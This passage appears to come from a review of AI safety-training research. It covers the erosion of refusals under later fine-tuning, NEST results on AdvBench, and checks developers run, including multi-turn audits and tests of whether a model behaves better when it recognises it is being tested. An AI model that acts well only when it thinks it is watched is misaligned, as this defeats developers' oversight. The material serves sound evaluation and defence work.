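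Subject matter may explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI's documents described AIs choosing between two actions, while Anthropic's discussed a whole character and its principles in many formats. Anthropic also followed the documents with chat training that included some safety examples. The amount of text doesn't explain the disagreement, because Anthropic's largest set of documents was about the same size as OpenAI's. Including reasons doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had rejected the other option. OpenAI's results show at least that broad safety material does not automatically carry over to realistic tasks, so training on failures isn't the only approach that can generalise poorly.

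### Whether the correction survives later training

Developers often keep training a model after they have made it safe, and a correction can wear off even if the later data is harmless. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that stock refusals are especially easy to lose because they have little connection to the rest of what a model has learned.

Researchers collected model responses to 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of the responses to ordinary instructions but over 20% of those to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". The researchers then trained models to answer harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject. The models learned both within about 100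 steps and gave them on new harmful prompts too, so learning to refuse in this way looked much like memorising an arbitrary string.

Their alternative, NEST, uses safe responses that explain what is wrong with the particular request. They fine-tuned three base models, each on a different safety dataset, then continued with ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the share of harmful responses on the AdvBench test before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

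| Safety dataset | Fixed refusals | The dataset's own responses | NEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| BeaverTails | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

NEST ended up best in every row, and fixed refusals ended up worst. Zhang and colleagues present NEST as a way to retain safety, but the table only partly supports that. On the first two datasets, harmful responses increased least with the dataset's own responses, by 17 and 55 percentage points, compared with 30 and 60 for NEST. Much of NEST's advantage there came from starting out safer. By the end, all nine models gave harmful responses to more than half of the prompts, so none of the types of training responses made safety durable.

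The result also complicates the advice to train on the model's own safe responses. Gupta and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which starts half of its responses to harmful instructions with the same words. Zhang and colleagues point out that a natural response, in their sense, must also depend on what the request says, so a response the model wrote itself may not qualify. A developer could sample several safe responses per failure and keep one that addresses the request.

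Later training doesn't always undo a correction. Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning, and the versions that had first trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage. However, that reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness. In the OpenAI experiment, where the later training covered only reasoning skills, the harm from the bad examples tended to disappear. This suggests what a model retains depends on whether the later stage trains the same behaviour.

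### Checks a developer can run

The most basic check is to test the model on failures that were left out of training. Holding back a whole category, such as every failure that involves email, gives a better idea of how far the correction reaches than holding back a random tenth of the collected failures, which mostly tests new wordings of familiar cases. The developer should also avoid using that test to choose between training methods, because each choice favours methods that happen to do well on it, and the score gradually stops being an independent measure.

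Testing a correction in other formats can show that it works only in one setting. A failure seen in chat can return when the model is doing an agent task with tools, has a different system prompt or is given another name. Even small changes in wording can matter. After training on the constitution, Claude models answered differently when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought.

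Single prompts miss failures that emerge over a conversation, so a developer also needs audits with many turns. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran about 1,800 automated investigations. It then ran a separate search of thirty rounds, in which ten auditors at a time followed up on earlier findings, and found some failures it had not seen before. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes two public tools: Petri 2.0, which conducts audits and is designed to make them more realistic, and Bloom, which generates tests for a behaviour the developer specifies. Using auditors and judges from several companies reduces the risk that they share the tested model's blind spots.

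The audit transcripts can also help show whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test. A developer can compare how often the model misbehaves in runs where it mentions being tested and in runs where it doesn't. A much higher rate in the second group is a warning sign, although the two groups may also differ in how tempting their scenarios are. A developer with access to the model's activations can also inhibit its representations of being tested and rerun the same scenarios. Because any such interference can change behaviour, the developer should also inhibit random directions as a control.

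Developers need to repeat all of these tests after every later stage of training, including stages unrelated to safety. They can also check before release whether the correction lasts by fine-tuning a copy of the model on ordinary data and running the safety tests on it. This is especially worthwhile for a model with downloadable weights or a public fine-tuning service, because other people will train it further and may never rerun the tests.
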